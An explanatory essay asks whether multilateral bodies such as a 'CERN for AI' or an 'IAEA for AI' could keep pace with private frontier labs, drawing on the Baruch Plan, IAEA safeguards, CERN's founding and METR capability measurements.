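# Whether multilateral public institutions can keep pace with private frontier AI labs

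## What keeping pace would mean

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. A multilateral public institution is a body that several states jointly fund and govern, by treaty or other agreement. Examples include CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A research institute that answers to a single government is public but not multilateral, and a nonprofit that tests AI models is neither.

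American companies produce the most powerful AI models today. Some governments and researchers want states to pool their resources and build such models together. Others want an international body to supervise the companies. An institution could fail at one of these tasks and still do the other well.

### Builders and overseers

A builder develops the technology itself. For AI, that means hiring researchers, acquiring compute (the processing capacity needed to train and run models) and training its own model. An overseer assesses, inspects or regulates those who build. CERN is a builder because it designs and runs its own accelerators, while the IAEA is an overseer whose inspectors visit reactors that others run. An overseer might be able to find out whether a model is dangerous even if it could never train a competitive one, and a first-rate public laboratory might have no authority over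 anyone.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) covers the same subject in more detail. The group that wrote it included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as academics. It lists eight functions that international efforts might perform. Four concern research and its spread: supporting safety research, building expert consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states put them into practice, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

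Developing frontier AI is the only function that would make an institution a builder in the full sense, and Ho and colleagues were lukewarm about it. They checked every function against four goals: spreading benefits, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and managing geopolitical risk. Developing frontier AI was never rated higher than "maybe", whereas setting standards was rated "yes" for two goals. They then grouped the functions into four model institutions.

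| Institution | What it would do | Older relatives | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish a scientific position on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little existing research; political pressure on the experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states adopt them, perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization, IAEA | Standards lag behind the technology; states need a reason to join |
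| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Dangerous uses spread along with the useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers, compute and models together for safety research | CERN, ITER (the fusion project) | Labs may refuse access to their models; safety researchers leave the labs |

Neither research body in the table has to compete with the labs. The Collaborative could buy access from them or pay them to develop what its members need. The Safety Project is patterned on CERN but would get its models by agreement with the leading developers.

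Public debate uses shorter names for the proposed institutions. A single international developer would be a jointly governed body with the sole right to train models above some level of capability. A "CERN for AI" would be a shared laboratory in which member states pool money, researchers and compute. An "IAEA for AI" would inspect data centres and training runs much as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. An Intelsat-like company would be jointly owned by many countries and sell AI services commercially, like the consortium that ran the first global network of communications satellites.

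### Speed, capability and safety

Comparing a fusion project with a satellite consortium or an AI regulator takes yardsticks plain enough to fit all of them.

Speed here means the time from when people know of a need to when an institution's action takes effect, usually called decision latency. This time includes negotiation, ratification, budgeting and hiring, and it continues after an agreement is signed.

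Capability means what an institution can build or, if its job is oversight, what it can measure. An inspectorate without its own model can still score well if its tests work on the newest models.

Safety is whether the institution prevents harm better than private control would have. This is the hardest yardstick to apply because it requires a comparison with events that did not happen. Safety is also what suffers under institutional capture, when a public body serves the interests of a firm, a state or its own staff instead of its stated purpose. Capture can be hard to see from outside, since a captured overseer may keep inspecting and publishing as before.

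The measures of keeping pace can conflict. Ho and colleagues observed that broad membership brings more diverse perspectives but makes institutions slower, and that it may still matter where the aim is long-term consensus. They suggested that smaller groups of states with frontier developers or relevant expertise might have to deal with urgent risks first.

### How fast the labs move

The most widely quoted measure of the labs' pace is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task took people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures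 how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The measure held up reasonably well when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, with most of the new values falling within the old confidence intervals. On 20 November 2026 METR published a further update with much longer tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's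 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays press figures from that update, according to which models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand and best read as approximate. At that rate the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven months.

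These results may not carry over to real work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have success criteria that a program can check. METR also timed people who had no prior knowledge of the project, so an insider would probably have needed less time. The November update added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

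Figures from inside a lab are lower as well. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Read as a 50% time horizon, that is a few hours at most, nowhere near a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws on such data to argue that the benchmark charts badly overstate both what the models can do and how quickly they improve. He has a good case on the level. On the rate he is less convincing, because the same OpenAI estimates stood at 23% and 13% in March, and a success rate that doubles in seven months is fast by the calendar of any public body. (OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they hand to agents, so even this comparison is loose.)

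A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, does not use task lengths. The research institute Epoch AI combines several dozen benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, though Epoch AI warns that its estimates from before 2023 are uncertain. Epoch AI later calculated a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. The index has no natural unit, so the gap between scores of 140 and 150 does not show how much more able one model is than the other. It can still be used to rank models and to date each change of leader.

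Those dates are close together. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before answering), o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, o1 for 104 days, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 16 days before o3 overtook it. The margins of error for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap, so o3 may not have actually overtaken it. Releases have continued at a similar rate. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and its successor about eleven weeks later, on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than the old one on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

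Released models may also understate the pace. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that progress there was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. About 80% of the speed-up could come from using AI in the research itself, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Thezvi points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the rate has hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear once unreleased models are included, but outsiders do not normally see those.

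All this costs a great deal of money. In 2023 Ho and colleagues illustrated the price of staying at the front with a press report on a four-year, $5 billion plan at Anthropic. By October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth at least $23,000. Over 250 working days the median figure comes to $600,000 for one researcher, before salary and before the cost of training any model. (OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices.)

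### Whether a public body has to match them

One camp holds that public institutions must match the labs, because states that depend on someone else's models can suddenly lose access to them. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access. Washington later lifted the restriction, but the episode gave other governments a concrete reason to consider building frontier models together. A coalition that did so could also use the models to repair security holes in critical infrastructure, or offer access to states that accept common rules, as Ho and colleagues suggested.

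The strength of this argument depends on what Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are a few months behind, a state that loses access to the best model loses fairly little. If the gap is wide and growing, dependence becomes dangerous and catching up becomes more expensive.

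Others think that public bodies cannot match the labs, even if they need to. Standard-setting among many states is slow, and Ho and colleagues remarked in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated. The labs also use their own best models for research, which helps them build better ones. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A public builder would have to rent such agents from the companies it was trying to catch, or do without. In the same survey, however, OpenAI's specialists still credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). As long as that remains true, a public laboratory that could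 attract the right people would have a chance of keeping pace.

A third view is that an overseer can be effective without matching the labs at all. METR's work at Anthropic is decent evidence for this. The nonprofit trains no frontier models, but a few of its staff reached a finding about the company's pace that an Anthropic co-founder largely accepted, according to Mother Jones (*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

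Still, an overseer has to keep pace in measurement, and even that is difficult. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer provide reliable measurements of time horizons above 16 hours. It released an update with longer tasks more than six months later. If time horizons double every four months, they roughly triple in that time.

The other condition is access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact non-public information and did redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR had access at the company's discretion, which Mother Jones contrasted with the independence of bank examiners. States could give an international inspector a right of entry that no company can withdraw. They would first have to agree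 to grant it, and Ho and colleagues expected more intrusive monitoring to make consensus harder to reach.

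## Nuclear energy: the international owner that was refused and the inspector that was built

In 1946, governments argued at length for the first time over international inspectors for a dangerous technology, nuclear energy. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had declared that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. A month later, the Soviet Union joined them in proposing a United Nations commission. The General Assembly set it up in January 1946 as the UN Atomic Energy Commission, with twelve member countries.

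The US government needed a position to take into that commission. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants to work one out. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power and development agency), chaired the group. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. The group toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, worked on little else for seven weeks, and finished their report on 16 March. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) recommended that an international body own and run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Historians usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

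### Why inspection alone seemed hopeless

Barnard and the other consultants first tried to design an inspection system. The common idea at the time was that nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The consultants concluded unanimously that this could not work as long as each country was free to run its own nuclear industry.

Part of the trouble was technical. Producing nuclear fuel and producing bomb material involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector at an enrichment plant (a factory that concentrates the fissile form of uranium) sees much the same machinery whether or not the owner is honest. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would also have to understand the technology as well as the people they were checking. The consultants remarked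 that nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. An agency that only inspected would fall behind because it would do no research of its own.

The consultants gave more weight to the human difficulties. According to one estimate, a single diffusion plant, a common type of enrichment plant, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. They doubted that anyone good enough for the job would want it, since it would consist largely of looking for evidence of bad faith. They also expected the host population to resent foreigners with legal immunities who pried into industrial secrets, and thought Americans would mind as much as anyone.

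National rivalry made this worse. If countries ran their own enrichment plants, each would fear that its neighbours were about to cheat, and that fear would give it a reason to cheat first. The consultants still considered inspection vital, but only as part of a system that left much less to inspect.

### An authority that would own the dangerous work

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority to both develop and oversee atomic energy. The authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made fissile material, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do all other nuclear work under licence.

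The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, any of three problems: obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or enriched uranium of the right quality, and making a weapon from it. Uranium mining was therefore dangerous, even though it is only the first step toward a bomb. Radioactive tracers for medicine and science were safe, as were small research reactors. Power reactors were a marginal case, which the consultants would allow nations to run on "denatured" fuel, containing an additive that makes it unsuitable for bombs. They estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. They also warned that the line between safe and dangerous would move as the technology changed, and that an agency would deserve confidence only if it was competent to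 redraw that line.

Ownership was supposed to make inspection easy. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else with a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, and inspectors would not have to determine what the uranium was for. The Authority's geologists would learn where illicit mining was possible because they would be surveying the world's deposits anyway. Its engineers would know about new enrichment methods because they would be developing them, and such work would attract better people than policing would. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no nation would hold a decisive share if the arrangement collapsed.

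The whole design depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful only in combination with it. The consultants acknowledged that control would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy out of clay or iron.

### Baruch's veto and Gromyko's answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, domestic politics had a lot to do with the choice. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once Baruch had assured the committee in writing that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards. Baruch drew most of his delegation from banking. The consultants declined to continue under him, partly because they wanted to be free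 to disagree in public.

Baruch addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He kept the international Authority and added that it must lead the world in atomic knowledge. The main change he proposed was to abolish the Security Council veto for violations of the atomic agreement. Under the UN Charter, the Council could penalise a country only if all five great powers agreed, so any of the five could veto its own punishment. Baruch argued that there would be too little time for a long debate, because once the Authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

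In return, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the Authority its know-how, but only after the control system was running. This caution had some basis, because Acheson's committee had estimated that disclosing just the information other countries needed to discuss the plan could save a capable rival as much as one year of a five-year effort.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later with a proposal that put disarmament before controls. His draft convention, as Wu describes it, would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons, obliged their owners to destroy them within three months, and left committees to work out the controls. He refused to give up the veto. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Gromyko's proposal, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs on the strength of a promise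 while the Soviet Union kept full control of its own industry. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and factories to an international owner while the Americans still had bombs.

On 30 December 1946, the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten countries voted for it, none opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In a newspaper report the next day, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, Kihss (1946) called the vote a triumph for the American plan and the veto the only major point of divergence. Gromyko had indeed conceded that the control bodies could take ordinary decisions by majority. But in July he had also rejected the American proposals, as a whole and in their separate parts, and Wu shows that the two sides later argued over such basic matters as whether the ban should precede the controls and whether the Authority could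 do weapons research.

Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the report, but it then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In March 1947 the Council sent it back for more work. The commission produced a second report in September 1947 and a third in May 1948, in which it admitted that it had reached an impasse. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6 in a non-binding resolution. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan, sooner than American intelligence analysts had expected, according to the National Security Archive. Truman announced the test in September, and the Assembly suspended the talks in November.

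Diplomacy moved quickly in its early stages. The consultants needed seven weeks, and the commission went from Baruch's speech to a majority report in just over six months. But the Soviet government did not want the deal. The Soviet papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* do show some movement, with Stalin approving a proposal in November 1946 for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. However, he had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

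The Americans were not fully committed either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that by the middle of 1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. This seems right, and it limits how much anyone can blame the veto or Baruch. The Soviet bomb took four years and the talks took nearly as long, but a faster commission would have changed little unless it also changed what Stalin and Truman wanted.

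### The inspector that governments accepted

The IAEA was founded in 1957, eleven years after Baruch's speech and eight years after the Soviet test. Its Statute charges it with carrying out inspections and helping countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It has no monopoly and runs no uranium mines or enrichment plants.

A Board of Governors made up of some of the member states takes most of the important decisions. Most questions need a simple majority, and budgets need two thirds. No state has a veto, although in practice the governors prefer consensus. If they find that a country has broken its safeguards obligations, they can report it to the Security Council. Only the Council can impose binding sanctions, and its permanent members can veto them. Gromyko was prepared to accept a similar arrangement in December 1946, with majority votes on routine inspections and a great-power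 veto on punishment.

Safeguards resemble a financial audit, with uranium and plutonium in place of money:

1. A government declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each facility that handles it.
2. The operator of each facility records everything that enters and leaves, and periodically measures what is there. The government reports the results.
3. Inspectors compare the operator's books with the government's reports. They count and weigh containers, and send samples to a laboratory.
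4. Cameras and tamper-evident seals cover the periods between visits.
5. The inspectors then calculate a balance: opening stock, plus arrivals, minus departures, minus closing stock.

With perfect measurements and no theft, the balance is zero. Real measurements contain errors, so there is usually a small remainder, and inspectors must judge whether the errors can explain it. This is harder in plants that process large quantities, where a small percentage error can amount to a lot of plutonium.

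At first the IAEA applied safeguards mostly to particular reactors and shipments. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of the late 1960s made its job much bigger. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Five countries kept their weapons and agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty openly treated the two groups unequally, whereas the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have put everyone's dangerous work under the same owner. The treaty also left enrichment under national control, which the plan's consultants had thought no inspectorate could handle.

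Iraq exposed the weakness of this arrangement. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited the material it declared, but it also ran a secret enrichment programme, some of it at the same nuclear centre they were visiting. They missed the programme because the audit covered only declared material and their routine work did not take them into buildings that Iraq had not declared. They learned how large it was only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers. The consultants had feared in 1946 that inspectors would miss technology that was new to them, but that was not the reason in Iraq. One of Iraq's methods was electromagnetic separation, which the Americans had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then abandoned.

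The IAEA's governors responded with the Additional Protocol, which they adopted in the 1990s, several years after the discovery. A country that accepts it declares far more, including uranium mines, research related to the fuel cycle, and the manufacture of certain equipment. It also gives inspectors access at short notice to places beyond the declared facilities, where they can swab surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. But the protocol is a separate agreement that each country has to bring into force for itself, so the delay in deciding continued after the governors adopted it, and a government with something to hide can decline to sign.

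Judging by Iraq, the 1946 consultants were right that inspectors would struggle wherever nations kept dangerous technology for themselves. But they were too pessimistic about the people involved, since the IAEA does recruit competent inspectors and most governments tolerate them. Few countries have nuclear weapons today. Alliances, cost and pressure from the great powers also explain this, and nobody can say with much confidence how much is due to the inspectors.

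### Promoting and policing at the same time

The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and inspects its use, which looks like an obvious conflict of interest. Its promotional role gives it reasons to think well of the states it assists and to avoid embarrassing governments whose cooperation it needs. This is one way institutional capture could begin.

The consultants of 1946 wanted one agency to both develop and oversee nuclear energy, because they thought development work would give the overseer its expertise. But their Authority would have run the dangerous plants itself, whereas the IAEA helps others run theirs. Its inspectors therefore have more to watch whenever its promotional work succeeds. The engineers it helps train also stay in their own countries and work for their own governments.

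The bargain may still have been worth making. A government with no interest in a bomb gains little from having inspectors on its own territory, whereas it may gain a good deal from technical assistance. An agency that offered only inspections would probably have had a harder time attracting members. The double task also explains little of what went wrong in Iraq, where the inspectors' limited rights of access are explanation enough. (The IAEA has a further role in nuclear safety, which governments enlarged with the conventions they adopted after Chernobyl.)

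### MAGIC: the international owner proposed again

Some advocates of AI safety have revived the idea of an exclusive international owner. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, highly secure facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for systems that could do most work at least as well as people.) Everyone else would be barred from training runs above a set amount of compute. Narrow AI models, which do one kind of task, would remain legal, much as the 1946 plan left tracers and research reactors to nations and companies.

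Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above the limit and check that the other members were enforcing it too. In the longer term they would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that did not comply. MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. They would move on to more powerful models only if they succeeded. Otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries.

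Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating research in one place could slow it down, and that letting in researchers from every member state could compromise security. They also expect developers to learn to get more capability out of less compute, so MAGIC would have to keep lowering its limit. They suggest starting at 10²⁴ operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times as much, so the ban would have outlawed repeating a training run that OpenAI had already completed.

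The MAGIC proposal does not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible. That is reasonable for a description of one desirable future, but the 1946 plan failed on its politics, even though conditions were in some ways unusually good. One government had a monopoly and was at least officially willing to give it up, and everybody had seen what the weapon did to two cities. MAGIC would have to take frontier development away from several competing companies, and from the governments that see them as a national asset, probably without any comparable demonstration of the danger. In TIME, supporters of MAGIC compared a worldwide cap on compute to how countries already handle uranium. The comparison overstates the precedent for MAGIC, because countries still mine and enrich uranium themselves and no international body has an exclusive right to do either.

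### An inspector first

Belfield takes more from the nuclear system that governments actually built. He describes four institutions that could support one another and would each grow in phases.

| Institution | Early steps | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation of frontier AI | Companies notify governments of large training runs and share safety tests | Risk assessments before training, audits of data centres, approval before release |
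| International AI Agency (an "IAEA for AI") | Joint testing of frontier models by national AI safety institutes | Common safeguards, monitoring of compliance, trial inspections of data centres |
| Secure Chips Agreement (a "Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI") | Unique identifiers and a registry for advanced chips | Random audits and security features on the chips themselves |
| US-led allied public-private partnership | A pilot project to develop frontier AI | More investment, absorption of remaining projects, agreements with adversaries |

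In Belfield's proposal, the incentive to take part is access to chips. A company that refused to follow its government's rules could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. A country whose rules the International AI Agency had not certified could not import the most advanced chips. Chip access would give the agency something to offer besides inspections, as technical assistance does for the IAEA. Like the IAEA, the agency would both spread benefits and monitor compliance.

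He expects the whole structure to take years or decades. The nuclear precedent supports that estimate, but the labs are moving faster than that. He is more optimistic that institutions, once they exist, will create their own pressure to close loopholes. He listed Executive Order 14110, which required American companies to report large training runs, among the rules to build on, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

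Other advocates go further and call a joint laboratory a distraction from inspection. In their view, a public laboratory that only tried to catch up with the companies would not restrain anyone. One that absorbed the companies and halted their separate work would improve safety, but they see no prospect of that happening. They therefore want governments to agree on red lines that no AI developer may cross, and then to create an inspectorate to check compliance. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both called for something like an IAEA for AI, so at least some companies say they would accept one.

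Nuclear history supports creating an international AI inspectorate before an international laboratory, since governments accepted international inspection of nuclear energy but refused international ownership. It gives less support to the idea that countries must agree on red lines before they create the institution. The IAEA was about a decade old when countries negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the treaty could rely on it because it already had staff and methods. A modest AI inspectorate that started with voluntary tests might likewise be useful before countries agreed on binding rules. Its measurements would be harder than the IAEA's, though, because inspectors can weigh plutonium but have no agreed unit for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or to escape control.

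### Chips, copies and companies

The analogy with nuclear energy is strongest for hardware. Belfield noted that each of the sensitive goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Frontier training also needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. He projected that the largest training run of 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. He thought regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies.

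But chips are a less dependable bottleneck than uranium. The need for uranium comes from nuclear physics, while the number of chips needed depends on how efficiently people currently train models. Belfield accepts that his scenarios would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary. Chips are also as ambiguous as the enrichment plants of 1946, because the same chips can run a permitted service or a forbidden training run. An inspector who has counted every chip still has to find out what they are doing. Belfield mentions one possible technique, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly selected chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

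The analogy with nuclear material fits trained models badly, because a model is a file and a thief can copy it without removing the original. The IAEA's balance of opening stock, arrivals, departures and closing stock would show nothing missing. An AI inspectorate could perhaps keep accounts of chips, but it would have to rely on the companies' security to protect the models themselves, and it could not safeguard an open-weight model once a company had published it.

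Zaidi and Dafoe point to further differences. States funded and controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI and will probably keep advancing it whatever governments do. AI is already used throughout the economy, so controlling it would disrupt far more than controlling uranium did in the 1940s. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, which makes it easier to agree on limits, but nobody has identified a level of AI capability beyond which further improvements add little.

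The role of companies changes the inspector's task most directly. The IAEA deals with governments, which answer for everything nuclear on their territory. An AI agency could do the same only if governments first gained the power to enter private data centres, examine unreleased models and stop training runs. Belfield therefore begins with domestic law. The need for these powers also makes the United States, where most of the leading labs are, as hard to do without as the Soviet Union was in 1946.

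## CERN: a joint laboratory at the front of its field

Physicists who attended the failed UN talks on atomic energy as expert advisers got to know one another and learned to work with diplomats. A few of them, including Oppenheimer, began to discuss privately what else governments might pay for together. *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961) traces the laboratory back to those conversations. Kowarski was one of CERN's founders, so this is an insider's history, but it is precise about who did what and when.

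From 1947, physicists in California were making discoveries with a new accelerator, a machine that speeds up particles and smashes them into things so that physicists can study what comes out. No single Western European government seemed willing to pay for a competitor. Atomic energy attracted public money, but also secrecy. The founders therefore chose high-energy physics, the study of the smallest constituents of matter, which benefited from the prestige of atomic energy but was far enough from uranium fission to avoid military secrets. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) rules out military work and obliges the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them available. The governments that founded CERN did not have to trust one another with anything dangerous, as the delegates to the UN commission did.

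### Digging before the treaty was in force

The first public proposal for the laboratory came in December 1949, at a cultural conference in Lausanne. Pierre Auger, who directed natural sciences at UNESCO, took it up. He picked physicists in a personal capacity and had them report to him, rather than following the usual procedure of asking governments to appoint official experts. As a result, a worked-out plan existed before the first formal meeting of governments in December 1951. The physicists proposed two machines: an accelerator second to none in the world, and a smaller, more conventional one that would let Europeans start experiments early.

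In February 1952 eleven governments agreed to set up a provisional organisation to plan the laboratory. It cost so little that within three months enough of them had ratified the agreement for it to take effect. Twelve governments were party to the permanent convention of 1 July 1953. It took effect on 29 September 1954, after ratification by at least seven states that would together pay three quarters of the budget.

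During the fifteen months in between, CERN had no legal authority to build anything, but its staff hired engineers, gave an architect design contracts and began excavating outside Geneva in May 1954. If ratification had failed, the work would have been wasted, but the sum at risk was small. The provisional organisation spent about 3.7 million Swiss francs in all, less than 3% of the 130 million its planners expected to need over seven years. The permanent organisation started with 120 staff and a complete specification for the smaller accelerator. The larger one, the Proton Synchrotron, was ready in November 1959.

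Getting from the first public proposal to a world-class machine thus took almost ten years, a little under half of which went on diplomacy and ratification. Kowarski credits the head start to a concrete and ambitious goal, scientists' involvement in planning at every stage, and the founders' willingness to begin with a small budget and a modest legal basis while governments negotiated the larger commitment. Starting small is probably the easiest of the three to copy.

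### One state, one vote, and several kinds of majority

A Council of member states governs CERN. Each state may send two delegates but has one vote, whatever it pays. Elliot Jones writes in *A "CERN for AI"* (2024), an essay for the London think tank Chatham House, that the Council decides by simple majority, but that is only the default. The convention, as amended in 1971, requires more than a simple majority for many of the important decisions.

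| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Matters with no special rule | Simple majority of the members voting |
| Programme budgets | Two thirds of the members voting |
| New programmes, the scale of contributions, choice or dismissal of a director-general, expulsion of a member | Two thirds of all members |
| Admission of a new member | All members |
| Amendments to the convention | Written acceptance by all members |

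When a decision needs two thirds of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Still, no single government can veto a new accelerator. Any government can veto an amendment, because amendments require unanimity, and getting every member to accept one can take years. The Council recommended a set of changes in December 1967, and the last acceptance arrived in the winter of 1970–71.

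Members can also choose which programmes to join and pay only for those, though each must join at least one basic programme. A majority can therefore start a project without forcing reluctant members to fund it. Those who join have some protection, because once the Council has capped a programme's spending for its first years, any participant can block a change to the cap.

The Council sets contributions every three years according to national income, so richer states pay more without gaining votes. A member that falls too far behind on its payments loses its vote. The director-general is the chief executive and attends Council meetings without voting. Neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from any government. The Council has to meet only once a year, so the laboratory's daily work can continue without waiting for its decisions.

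### Against the American laboratories

CERN's main early rival was Brookhaven, a US national laboratory on Long Island. In 1952 physicists there invented strong focusing, an arrangement of magnets that keeps a particle beam narrow and makes much higher energies affordable. CERN's planners took up the idea within months, and one of its inventors, Stanley Livingston, spoke in favor of their project. Brookhaven then won approval for a similar machine of its own. Kowarski calls what followed a friendly race, in which CERN led and finished first.

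Brookhaven's accelerator started in 1960, and physicists there made more of the early discoveries. They found a second kind of neutrino, then a small and unexpected difference in how matter and antimatter behave, and in 1974 the J/psi particle, which a group at Stanford found at the same time. A common explanation is that American teams had more experience in designing experiments and detectors. CERN matched its rival in hardware about ten years after Lausanne, but took much longer to match it in results. A public AI laboratory might have the same trouble, because a state can buy processors faster than it can assemble people who know how to use them well.

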